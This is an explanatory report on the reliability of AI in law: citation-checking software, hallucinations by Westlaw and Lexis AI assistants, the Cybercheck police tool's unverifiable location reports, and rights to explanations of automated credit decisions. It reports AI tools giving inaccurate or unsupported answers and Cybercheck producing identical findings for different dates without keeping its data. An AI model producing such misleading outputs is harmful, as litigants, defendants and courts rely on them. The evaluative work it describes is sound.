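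The researchers also checked GPT-5's false alarms and found that some had flagged real mistakes by the original human writers, such as *Plyer v. Doe* for *Plyler v. Doe*. They corrected the answer key, but because they rechecked only GPT-5's alarms, the corrected scores may slightly overstate its performance.

### Why rare errors make alarms less reliable

About a quarter of the citations in the test texts (1,107 of 4,499) contain an error. Careful lawyers make far fewer errors, so a larger share of the alarms on their filings would be false.

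The texts contain about 306 correct citations for every 100 wrong ones. If each false alarm concerns a different citation, GPT-5's 122 false alarms mean that it wrongly flags about 40% of correct citations, and Claude Code's 20 mean about 6%. The next table applies these rough rates to 1,000 citations. The first row uses the error rate in the test, the second uses GPT-5.1's rate of invented citations, and the third assumes one error in 100.

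| Wrong citations per 1,000 | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: share of alarms that are right | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 208 | 301 | 41% | 154 | 49 | 76% |
| 66 | 56 | 373 | 13% | 41 | 60 | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% | 6 | 64 | 9% |

As errors become rarer, the software has fewer to find, but the number of correct citations it can wrongly flag stays nearly the same. The figures are approximate because the software may flag a quotation or a summary rather than a whole citation, and it can flag one citation several times.

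The software could still save work. In the bottom row, GPT-5 would leave about 596 citations unflagged, and fewer than two of them would be wrong. Someone with no time to check everything could start with the 404 it flagged. In a brief like Feldman's, with 14 invented cases and 46 real ones, GPT-5 might flag all 14 and about 18 of the real ones. Looking up those 32 would have taken him less time than looking up all 60, though the rules would still have required him to read every case he cited.

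### The same problem in scientific references

Fabricated citations also appear in papers submitted to scientific conferences. The company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Another conference, ICLR, screened its 2026 submissions with software and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but reported a significant rate of false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well such software works on 2,526 references, some correct and some with one of 14 kinds of error. These range from a nonexistent journal to a title that differs from the real one by a word or two. The test covers only the details of each reference, not whether the cited paper supports the claim.

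Depending on the tool, 4.3% to 70.2% of correct references were wrongly flagged. The researchers consider it realistic that about 2% of references are hallucinated. The table applies the tools' measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them hallucinated.

| Tool | Hallucinated references found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
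| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with searches of three catalogues | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

A conference that relied on DeepSeek-V3.2 would have to check about 700 references by hand to find 18 bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the models used alone, but misses half of the hallucinated references. Because each false alarm also casts suspicion on a named author, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger want people to review every alarm before anyone acts on it.

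The combination in the last row starts with bibtex-updater, a program that applies fixed rules and sends a language model only the references those rules cannot settle. The combination would probably do worse elsewhere, because the same researchers developed the program alongside the test. Even with these results, about two of its three alarms would be false.

Models also wrongly flagged correct references more often when the papers were too recent to be in their training data. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the correct references in the main test, but 75.9% of correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025. A model that checks legal citations from memory could also wrongly flag real citations to recent decisions.

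A checker's score also depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference, and conferences have not agreed on a definition. Four of the 14 error types involve a real paper with some details wrong, and the top-ranked tool changes if flagging these counts as a false alarm. The distinction would matter a great deal in practice if, as Naser's audit suggests, most references that fail a strict check are garbled versions of real works.

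### When a missing record looks like an invention

Giving GPT-5.1 access to three scholarly catalogues helped it find more errors but also made it wrongly flag more correct references. The increase in false flags was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrongly flagged about 3.4 times as many correct references with database searches as without them. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger explain that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Real papers are often missing from at least one catalogue. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if every catalogue lacks the paper or the details contradict each other, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person.

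Legal checkers have the same problem, because correct citations can be missing from CourtListener. In the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, about 10% of distinct citations (2,854 of 27,949) returned nothing there. Most of these used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, the two main subscription databases. The researchers left such citations unaltered, so the part of the test set used for scoring contained 132 that were correct but missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code 10.6%.

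A case's absence from the free database is some evidence that it was invented, but the chance that it was depends on how common inventions are. Suppose CourtListener lacks every invented case and 10% of real ones. If one citation in 100 is invented, then among 1,000 citations, 10 invented cases and about 99 real ones will be missing, so a missing case has only a 9% chance of being invented. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance rises to about 41%. In both situations, most of the cases flagged by a checker that treats every missing case as fake would be real.

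GPT-5 did better than Gemini partly because it kept searching. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 unsettled instead of calling them false. In one excerpt, a lawyer cited *Walters v. Benedict College*. The agent could not find the case in CourtListener, but it found a document from another federal court through a web search that cited the same case with the same number, and accepted this as confirmation.

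Feldman had described a similar habit, and Failla's objection to it applies here too. Another court's citation shows what that court thought a case decided, but a lawyer still has to read the case. A mention in a court document is usually good enough proof that a case exists. It may become less reliable as invented cases enter the record, since an agent that searched for either of the two fictitious cases in the Georgia order could find it cited by a court. Claude Code more often looked for the text of the decision, which is better evidence of what the case says but does not confirm the citation number.

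Limited access also helps explain why every agent did badly on page numbers. Of the decisions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, because the official numbering often comes from commercial publishers. Even a better model could not check a page number that is missing from its copy of the decision. CourtListener also does not record whether a later court has overruled a decision, so a checker that relies on it could miss that.

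Judicial opinions in the United States are in the public domain, but finding them can be expensive. The official system for federal court records charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. People who represent themselves seldom have a subscription and often do not know that a chatbot can invent cases. If the tenant put her assistant's citation into a court filing, she could be penalized for a mistake she had no affordable way to detect. Liu and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties will solve this, and warn that people without lawyers may give up on AI. They recommend better checking software, clearer guidance for people without lawyers, and free public access to case law.

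Canada is closer to that. CanLII, a nonprofit run by the country's law societies, offers free judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case cited by AI exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Such a search would help a tenant who wants to check her answer, but it would not have made Feldman read his cases, since he already had free access to Westlaw at the library.

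## Legal research tools built on subscription databases

Westlaw and Lexis now have AI assistants that answer legal questions with links to documents in their own collections, which subscribers can open. Because the assistants search real documents, they should rarely invent cases. But in the main independent test, from spring 2024, three such assistants made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer on 17% to 33% of questions. In most of the published examples, the answer misdescribed a real case. A subscriber can find the error by reading the case, but someone who receives the answer and has no account sees only the case's name and number.

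### From question to linked answer

A lawyer types a question in plain English. The software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searches the collection for documents with similar numbers. As in other retrieval systems, a language model then answers from the best matches and cites them, but only subscribers can open the links. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical design, though the vendors publish few details.

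When the researchers tested it in 2024, Lexis+ AI had access to LexisNexis's cases, statutes, regulations and practical guides. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research covered a similar range, plus editors' notes on the cases. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, searched only guides and checklists written by the company's lawyers. All three gave subscribers some evidence of how they had reached an answer by showing which documents they had retrieved, but they did not show which passages the model had received.

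The search can go wrong because similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. They think the search retrieved it because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short text used "judge" nine times.

### A number that belongs to another case

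Many court decisions never appear in a printed series of law reports, so Westlaw and Lexis give them numbers of their own. In 2019 WL 1396975, the first part is the year, WL stands for Westlaw, and the rest is a serial number. The citation doesn't include the parties or the subject, so a reader usually needs Westlaw to identify the case.

In 2025, a Pennsylvania lawyer used this number in two briefs for a woman who blamed a contaminated cleaning product for her injuries. He cited it as *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, a Pennsylvania appeal decision of March 27, 2019. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (2025), Judge Baylson found that the parts of the citation led to three different cases:

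| Part of the citation | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* | A 1997 decision of the North Carolina Supreme Court |
| Court file number 1712 EDA 2018 | An unrelated criminal appeal |
| 2019 WL 1396975 | *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York federal case of March 28, 2019 |

A Westlaw subscriber who enters the number immediately sees that it belongs to a different case. A reader without access may not notice anything odd, because the number fits the date to within a day. If she searches a free database and finds no such case from 2019, she could reasonably assume the database is incomplete, as it often is for decisions with Westlaw numbers.

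The lawyer said he had meant to cite a different case and blamed tired proofreading, but that did not explain why the three parts disagreed. Baylson thought the citation looked like an AI invention assembled from real cases, but the lawyer never said whether he had used AI. The example therefore shows how a database number can hide a mistake, but it does not show that a legal research tool made this one. Baylson removed the lawyer from the case, so the client would need a new lawyer to refile her lawsuit.

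### Is the case still good law?

A citator is an index of how later decisions have treated a case. Westlaw's is KeyCite and Lexis's is Shepard's. A red flag in KeyCite means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, so a lawyer still has to find out which one.

An answer can be wrong even when no court has overturned the case it cites. In a trial run before the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws. It presented the standard as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled the standard's source, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in 2022. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey*, had not been overturned, and carried a positive Shepard's symbol.

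A citator may even make an error harder to find. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeatedly state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case with a red flag. In one instance, the rule came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, and the decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. If they are right, the tool left out the citation because of the same flag that would have alerted the reader to the problem.

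### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded the answers themselves. A grader who had not seen the original grades regraded a sample of 48 and agreed 85% of the time.

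The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. An example of the second kind would be an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They called a response incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave irrelevant information, or left out citations for its main claims.

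The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and shows how many of the rest were hallucinations.

| Tool | Correct and supported | Incomplete | Hallucination | Hallucinations among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no database and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain mistakes and took longer to check.

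The researchers checked whether citations supported an answer only when the answer was correct, and their overall rates combine wrong answers with correct ones that had bad citations. Their examples suggest that wrong answers and bad citations often occur together. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. It also presented a promise by the company that ran the online game *Second Life* as the court's own view. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as law and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

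Opening the source would expose all three errors, but it does not expose every mistake. Poor searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. If the search misses the decisive case, a lawyer who reads only the cited sources may never learn of it. Reasoning mistakes, which contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, are easier to catch because the cited document often contains the correct information.

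Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether searching a database had eliminated hallucinations, as some marketing suggested. They do not claim that lawyers would see the same error rates in ordinary use. The tools have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a second generation of its assistant soon afterward.

### Access to the tools and the vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a company spokesperson said that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not designed to do, and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". The study quoted a Westlaw executive, Mike Dahn, as saying that database search reduces hallucinations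 "to nearly zero". In LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the man who had interviewed Dahn objected that Dahn was talking about AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had not been able to test.

Both objections were fair. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers added AI-Assisted Research to the study. That tool gave about twice as many correct, supported answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinations.

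Dahn replied that internal tests showed an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both this figure and the 42% measured by Magesh and colleagues could be right, because Magesh and colleagues asked harder questions and did not count incomplete answers as accurate. Only the vendors know what customers usually ask, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the company's test questions were typical.

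LexisNexis made a narrower promise for its new version: "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". If this means only that each link leads to a real document, a citation to *Luther v. Locke* is consistent with the promise. A lawyer who took it to mean that the document supports the answer would then expect more than the company promised.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) prefers the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only made-up content. He also asks how much harm errors do and whether an answer with an error can still be useful. Magesh and colleagues agree that a flawed answer can be a good start for research. However, this mainly helps a lawyer who continues the research, and a client who receives only the conclusion would get the error without that benefit.

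### Where the tools stand now

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the best-known later test, does not include either market leader. It tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025 on 200 research questions. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and lawyers and librarians graded the responses without knowing who had written them. The specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. The four products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their scores.

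Some of the companies Vals AI tested are also its customers, and it lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. If vendors tend to withdraw after poor results, the published scores make the market look better than it is. Vals AI removed links to proprietary sources to keep the grading blind, so the graders could not use those links to check answers as a subscriber would.

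Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, did test Westlaw and Lexis, but on a different task. They put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to the vendors' tools for comparing laws across all fifty states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. The reported error counts imply that the correct answer was "yes" for about 40% of the questions, so always answering "no" would have been right about 60% of the time.

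Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws it should have found, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it reported that Alaska's statutes let the state recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, but it cited unrelated sections, so a reader who opened them could notice the mistake. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the laws, and when it leaves out a law, the reader has no citation to open. For the same question, it omitted Alabama, which has such a statute.

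These scores may be too harsh on the commercial tools. Some of the researchers had helped develop a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. The answer key came from a US Department of Labor survey that had missed some laws, and correcting it raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers mainly checked STARA's apparent errors because the commercial tools had too many to check. But Lexis's tool had also found laws in two states that the survey had missed, so at least some of the commercial tools' apparent errors were correct answers. Westlaw's tool also limited each question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background information they gave it.

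Other recent evidence is anecdotal. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants whether Missouri would recognise temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not say what the assistant had reported. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the research on legal AI and finds that studies appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each study tests particular tools on particular tasks. The 2024 test still seems to be the strongest independent evidence on how Westlaw and Lexis answer open-ended questions, but it is too old to show how often their current assistants are wrong.

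### What each reader can check

The table shows how four people involved in a lawsuit could check the same citation.

| Reader | Does the case exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it still good law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with a subscription | Opens the link | Reads the decision | Uses the citator |
| Opposing lawyer with a subscription | Looks up the number | Reads the decision | Uses the citator |
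| Client | Asks the lawyer or tries a free database | Reads a copy, perhaps with help | Asks the lawyer |
| Person without a lawyer | Tries a free database or a law library | Reads the decision, if it turns up | Needs a citator at a library, or has to search for later cases |

The main burden on the subscribing lawyer is the time it takes to check an answer. Magesh and colleagues write that lawyers can either check every statement and citation by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, or rely on answers whose error rate they do not know. A client may never learn which the lawyer chose. If the tenant hired a lawyer who forwarded her an assistant's answer, she would be no more able to open the links than before, but she could ask the lawyer for a copy of the case.

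The opponent has a strong reason to check, and sometimes a right to see the source. In *Allbaugh v. University of Scranton* (2025), the university could not find a decision that Allbaugh had cited with a Westlaw number. It pointed out that a local court rule required him to supply a copy of any unpublished case he relied on. The court could not find the decision either and ordered him to explain the citation. A rule like this makes the person who cites a closed source responsible for giving others a copy, and it could also help someone without a lawyer whose opponent has a subscription. But it applies only after a citation is filed in court, so it would not help the tenant decide whether to sue.

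### What the subscription pays for

Legal publishers add their own work to the public documents they charge for. Thomson Reuters says that more than 650 lawyers write and edit its Practical Law guides. Its editors also summarise cases and sort them by subject. A citator, which CourtListener lacks, needs constant updating as courts issue new decisions. Somebody has to pay for this work, and the lawyers who subscribe can open the sources and judge the result.

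The Vals AI test gives this argument some support, since the specialist products had better sources than ChatGPT overall. Vals AI concludes that a proprietary database can make a difference even when most of its contents are public. ChatGPT had better sources only for questions that needed the most recent information, because it could search the open web, while specialist products often search only their own collections.

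Publishers have good reason to charge for summaries and citators, which cost money to edit. That cost is a weaker reason to withhold the text of a judgment from someone whose case may depend on it, because the publisher did not write the judgment and the text is in the public domain.

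## Criminal evidence and credit scores drawn from closed data

Someone who faces a murder charge or loses a contract because of a computer-generated report often cannot check its sources the way a lawyer can open a case cited by Westlaw. Yet the report is about them, and they may be the first to notice a mistake. US police used a tool called Cybercheck to place murder suspects near crime scenes, but its maker did not keep most of the data behind the results, so they may now be impossible to check. In Austria, a phone company turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment, and the firm that produced the assessment treated the details as a trade secret. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the firm had to explain to the customer and who decides how much of the secret she may see.

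### From an email address to a crime scene

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to police for as little as $309 a case. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) draws on court filings, police records and interviews to describe what the company promised. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that Cybercheck used only "open source" data, which in police work means public information that officers can collect without a warrant. The software itself was secret. More than 700 algorithms supposedly combined a suspect's names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile" and found the wireless networks that the profile had come into contact with. Mosher said the process needed no human help once an investigator had entered the case details.

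The Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Rankin* (2024) quotes a report that gives "an email ID hitting off a wireless access point" as an example of a useful trace. Linking that trace to a suspect takes several steps. The email address and the phone or computer that made contact must both be his. The contact must have happened at the right time, the access point must have been near the scene, and the suspect must have had the device with him. Cybercheck's reports supplied names and numbers for some of these steps but no records that would let a reader confirm them.

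In August 2022, for example, police in Akron, Ohio, received a three-page Cybercheck report on Phillip Mendoza, whom they suspected of a shooting that had killed a small child two years earlier. Search warrants for his phone's location and for Google's location data had not placed him at the scene. The report did place him there, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. It listed two wireless devices near the scene and an email address that was supposedly his. Cybercheck's maker, Global Intelligence, never explained exactly how it had linked him to the devices or the email address.

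A report on two other Akron suspects, Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey, relied on the network address of a security camera. NBC News took the details from a defence filing for a 2024 story, which the AI Incident Database reprints. The software had supposedly searched 1.1 million gigabytes of data over 21 days, and Mosher testified that its conclusions were 98.2% accurate. The defence's experts could not find the social media accounts named in the report, which also assigned the same email address to both men.

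### The same visit on two dates

Mendoza's case accidentally tested the software, because someone at the police department had apparently entered the wrong date. The shooting happened on August 2, 2020, but the request was for August 20. Cybercheck still found Mendoza's profile at the address. It later produced a second report with the correct date but the same devices, time of day and accuracy score.

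The company told Wired that it stands by both reports and that such repetition is "not uncommon". Somebody who lives or works near an address might return to it at the same hour, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for every other detail to match too. A simpler explanation is that the date made no difference to the output. If so, the report would have placed Mendoza at the scene whether or not he was there that night, and it would be worth no more as evidence than a citation that accompanies right and wrong answers equally often.

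One pair of reports can't show how often this happened. Police could have found out by submitting old cases with wrong dates, or with the names of people known to have been elsewhere, but neither Wired nor NBC describes such a test.

Mosher testified in November 2022 that in about 2,900 location searches since January 2021, only one person was not where Cybercheck had placed them. This is hard to reconcile with the scores on the reports. If a score were the chance that a report is right, 2,900 reports with a score of 98.2% would include about 52 errors, and 2,900 with a score of 93.13% would include about 199. The scores may mean something else, but Mosher testified that Cybercheck keeps no record of how it calculates them.

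His figure also conflicts with what some customers reported. An Ohio state investigator wrote to the company that an email provider had no record of an address in a Cybercheck report. A detective in Aurora, Colorado, wrote that a resident had never owned the router that Cybercheck located at their home. An analyst in Mississippi called the information she had received about a missing child "completely false".

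Others had better experiences. Aurora's police found Cybercheck useful in two of five cases, although neither led to an arrest. In Illinois, a report placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, and police later learned that the two had lived there. But the report came without evidence, so the sergeant in charge couldn't show a judge where the information came from and couldn't use it to get a search warrant.

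### Data that nobody kept

Mosher's main defence is that Cybercheck doesn't need to disclose how it reached a result, because a skilled investigator with the report could find the same public information and reach the same result. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training company whose courses Mosher had taken, reviewed some reports for Wired and disagreed. He said an analyst can learn that a device contacted a wireless network only by intercepting the signal or having the logs of the device or the network, and neither is public. Global Intelligence replied that outside analysts do replicate its findings by hand, but did not address his point about the logs.

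In a Texas murder case, a report placed the suspect's profile near a wireless printer with 97.25% accuracy, but nobody could find the printer by the time the court examined the evidence.

Mosher testified that Cybercheck keeps only the information it classifies as relevant, all of which goes in the report. It uses everything else, including anything that contradicts the report, to calculate the accuracy score and then doesn't archive it. He said that keeping it all was unrealistic because "it's zettabytes of data". (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) That volume would explain why the company didn't save every page it searched, but not why it didn't save the few records that connected Mendoza's profile to two wireless devices, which would have taken up very little space. If secrecy was the concern, a cryptographic commitment (a short code computed from the data that doesn't reveal them)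 would at least have allowed a later check for changes.

In the Ohio Court of Appeals case *State v. Carr* (2024), against two brothers, defence lawyers in Akron asked for the sources, data and software. The prosecution had given them the report and said it had nothing else to give. Mosher testified that in another case he had offered to meet the defence's experts and spend days showing them how the technology worked. He would not send them the material, even under a protective order limiting what they could do with it.

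It is uncertain what such a visit would have revealed. Donald Malarcik, who represented several of the defendants, told Wired that experts in one case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code for searching public websites, although Mosher had described a million. Mosher did not respond to this claim. Even with the full code, the experts could not have checked the report on Mendoza without the data that Cybercheck had used.

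### What courts and prosecutors did

| Defendant | What happened to the Cybercheck evidence |
|---|---|
| Adarus Black and Salah Mahdi, Ohio | The defence did not challenge it. Juries convicted both men of murder, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. |
| A defendant in New York | In 2023, the judge barred it because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. |
| Javion Rankin, Ohio | The trial judge barred it after Mosher withheld the software. The appeals court reversed the order. |
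| Demonte and Demetrius Carr, Ohio | The trial judge barred it when the prosecution could not supply the software and data. The appeals court reversed the order. |
| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Prosecutors dropped it two days before a hearing on its reliability. He later pleaded guilty. |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | The prosecutor dropped it halfway through such a hearing. A jury convicted him without it. |

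The convictions and the guilty plea don't show that Cybercheck was right, because there was other evidence or the report was no longer part of the case. Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the prosecutor in Akron's county, told Wired that in the cases that went to trial, Cybercheck had found things that detectives also found. Such agreement would be impressive if the software had run without the names of police suspects, but in Mendoza's case, police had asked specifically whether he was at the scene.

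The Ohio appeals court decided both of its cases in September 2024 without ruling on whether Cybercheck works. Rankin's trial judge had tried to reproduce the report's findings with Google and included images from the search in the order. The appeals court held that a judge may not investigate the facts independently. Judges can look up the law for themselves, as the Georgia judges did when they searched for the invented divorce cases, but they generally have to take the facts from the parties. A trial judge therefore can't investigate evidence on behalf of a side that is unable to examine it.

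In the Carr case, the Ohio Court of Appeals found that the trial judge had imposed the most severe remedy too quickly. The judge had given the prosecution 48 hours to produce material it did not have. Nobody had subpoenaed Mosher. The defence had waited until two weeks before the trial to ask for a court order and had never asked for a hearing on the method's reliability.

The appeals judges left open whether prosecutors must obtain such material themselves. Ohio's rules require prosecutors to share what is "reasonably available" to them, and the judges saw an argument that this includes the data and software of a company whose tool is only for law enforcement. If the rules don't cover that material, police can buy a conclusion from a private company and truthfully tell the defendant that they have nothing more to share.

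Courts sometimes admit evidence produced by secret software. In *People v Wakefield* (2022), the defence had received about 1,500 pages on a DNA program called TrueAllele but still wanted its source code. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the use of the results because the trial judge had held a hearing and found that scientists generally accepted the method. Another laboratory can also often retest a DNA sample, whereas the wireless contact in a Cybercheck report left nothing to retest.

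Some of the most serious claims about Mosher remain allegations. Defence lawyers accuse him of lying under oath about his experience as an expert witness, and the local sheriff's office confirmed in 2024 that it was investigating. Canadian prosecutors contradicted his testimony that he had appeared in two trials in Canada, which an Akron prosecutor attributed to a "lost-in-translation issue". Mosher also testified that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed Cybercheck, but a university spokesman told NBC that it had not. The two reports on Mendoza and the missing data are better established, since the company stands by the reports and Mosher himself described what Cybercheck discards.

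Excluding a report from trial also comes too late to prevent an arrest. Gomez (2024), in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, reports that New York State Police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 criminal complaint against Edward Holley over a 2003 murder. Messages between an investigator and Mosher show that both knew county prosecutors had concerns about the evidence.

### A refused phone contract

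The Austrian dispute was about data and a method that a company had but did not want to reveal. A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, on the grounds that her credit standing was insufficient. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. If that is right, a general description of the agency's scoring method would not have helped her much, because she needed to know how her own data had led to a refusal.

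The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to a commentary by the firm Inventa, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrets. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, because it had neither provided the information nor properly justified withholding it. The court enforcing this decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

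According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because it would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

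An invented example shows why a formula alone might not help her. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and gets 55: 30 for her payment history, 15 for her age and 10 for one year at her current address. With five years at the address, she would have received 20 points instead of 10 and passed with 65. If the company tells her this, she can see that her time at the address decided the outcome, and if she has actually lived there for six years, she can point out the error. She could not find that error from equations with no values filled in.

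The words "actually applied" require something like the faithfulness that Wallat and colleagues want from citations. An explanation written afterwards could fit the refusal and still leave out the real reason. CK could check the facts about herself in an honest explanation, but she would have to trust the company's account of how its system had used them. To verify that account, someone would need to rerun the assessment with her data.

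### Trade secrets before a court

Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The provision is section 4(6) of the Data Protection Act, according to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or protected data about other people, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

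This would have made a difference in Akron, where Mosher withheld the software and the trial judges had nothing to inspect. It lets someone with no stake in the company's profits decide what stays secret. But the judge inspects the material to decide what CK may see, not to check whether her score was right. A judge could read the whole formula and conclude that it is a genuine secret without learning that the agency had the wrong address for her.

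Judges and officials may also lack the skill to test a scoring system, and they would be examining it without CK, who knows the facts of her own life. It would probably work best for CK to see all the data about herself and how they affected the result, while the court, perhaps with an expert, examines the parts of the formula that competitors could copy. The ruling allows this but does not require it. The Court of Justice did not decide CK's dispute, which went back to the Austrian court.

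### The American credit file

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as amended, requires a lender that refuses an application because of a credit report to tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of her file, which generally must show where the information came from. If she disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong or the agency can't verify it.

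The last part of the rule places the burden of proof on the agency, which must delete any entry that nobody can confirm. The applicant doesn't have to prove that an old debt isn't hers. Under a similar rule, Cybercheck would have had to remove the email address that, according to the provider, had never existed. It might also have had to remove the link between Mendoza and the two wireless devices.

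American law gives a refused loan applicant more access to her data than to the scoring method. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that counted against her, and a separate law entitles her to the lender's principal reasons for refusing. But she can't demand the formula or an explanation of how each entry changed her score. If every entry in her file is correct but the formula is badly designed, seeing the file won't reveal the problem. The GDPR explanation could reveal it, for example by showing that a recent move had lowered her score more than an unpaid bill would have.

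### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

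Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when an employee makes the final decision using a score. The organisation using the system owes the explanation, so CK would have had to ask the phone operator, which might know little about how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would probably add little to her case.

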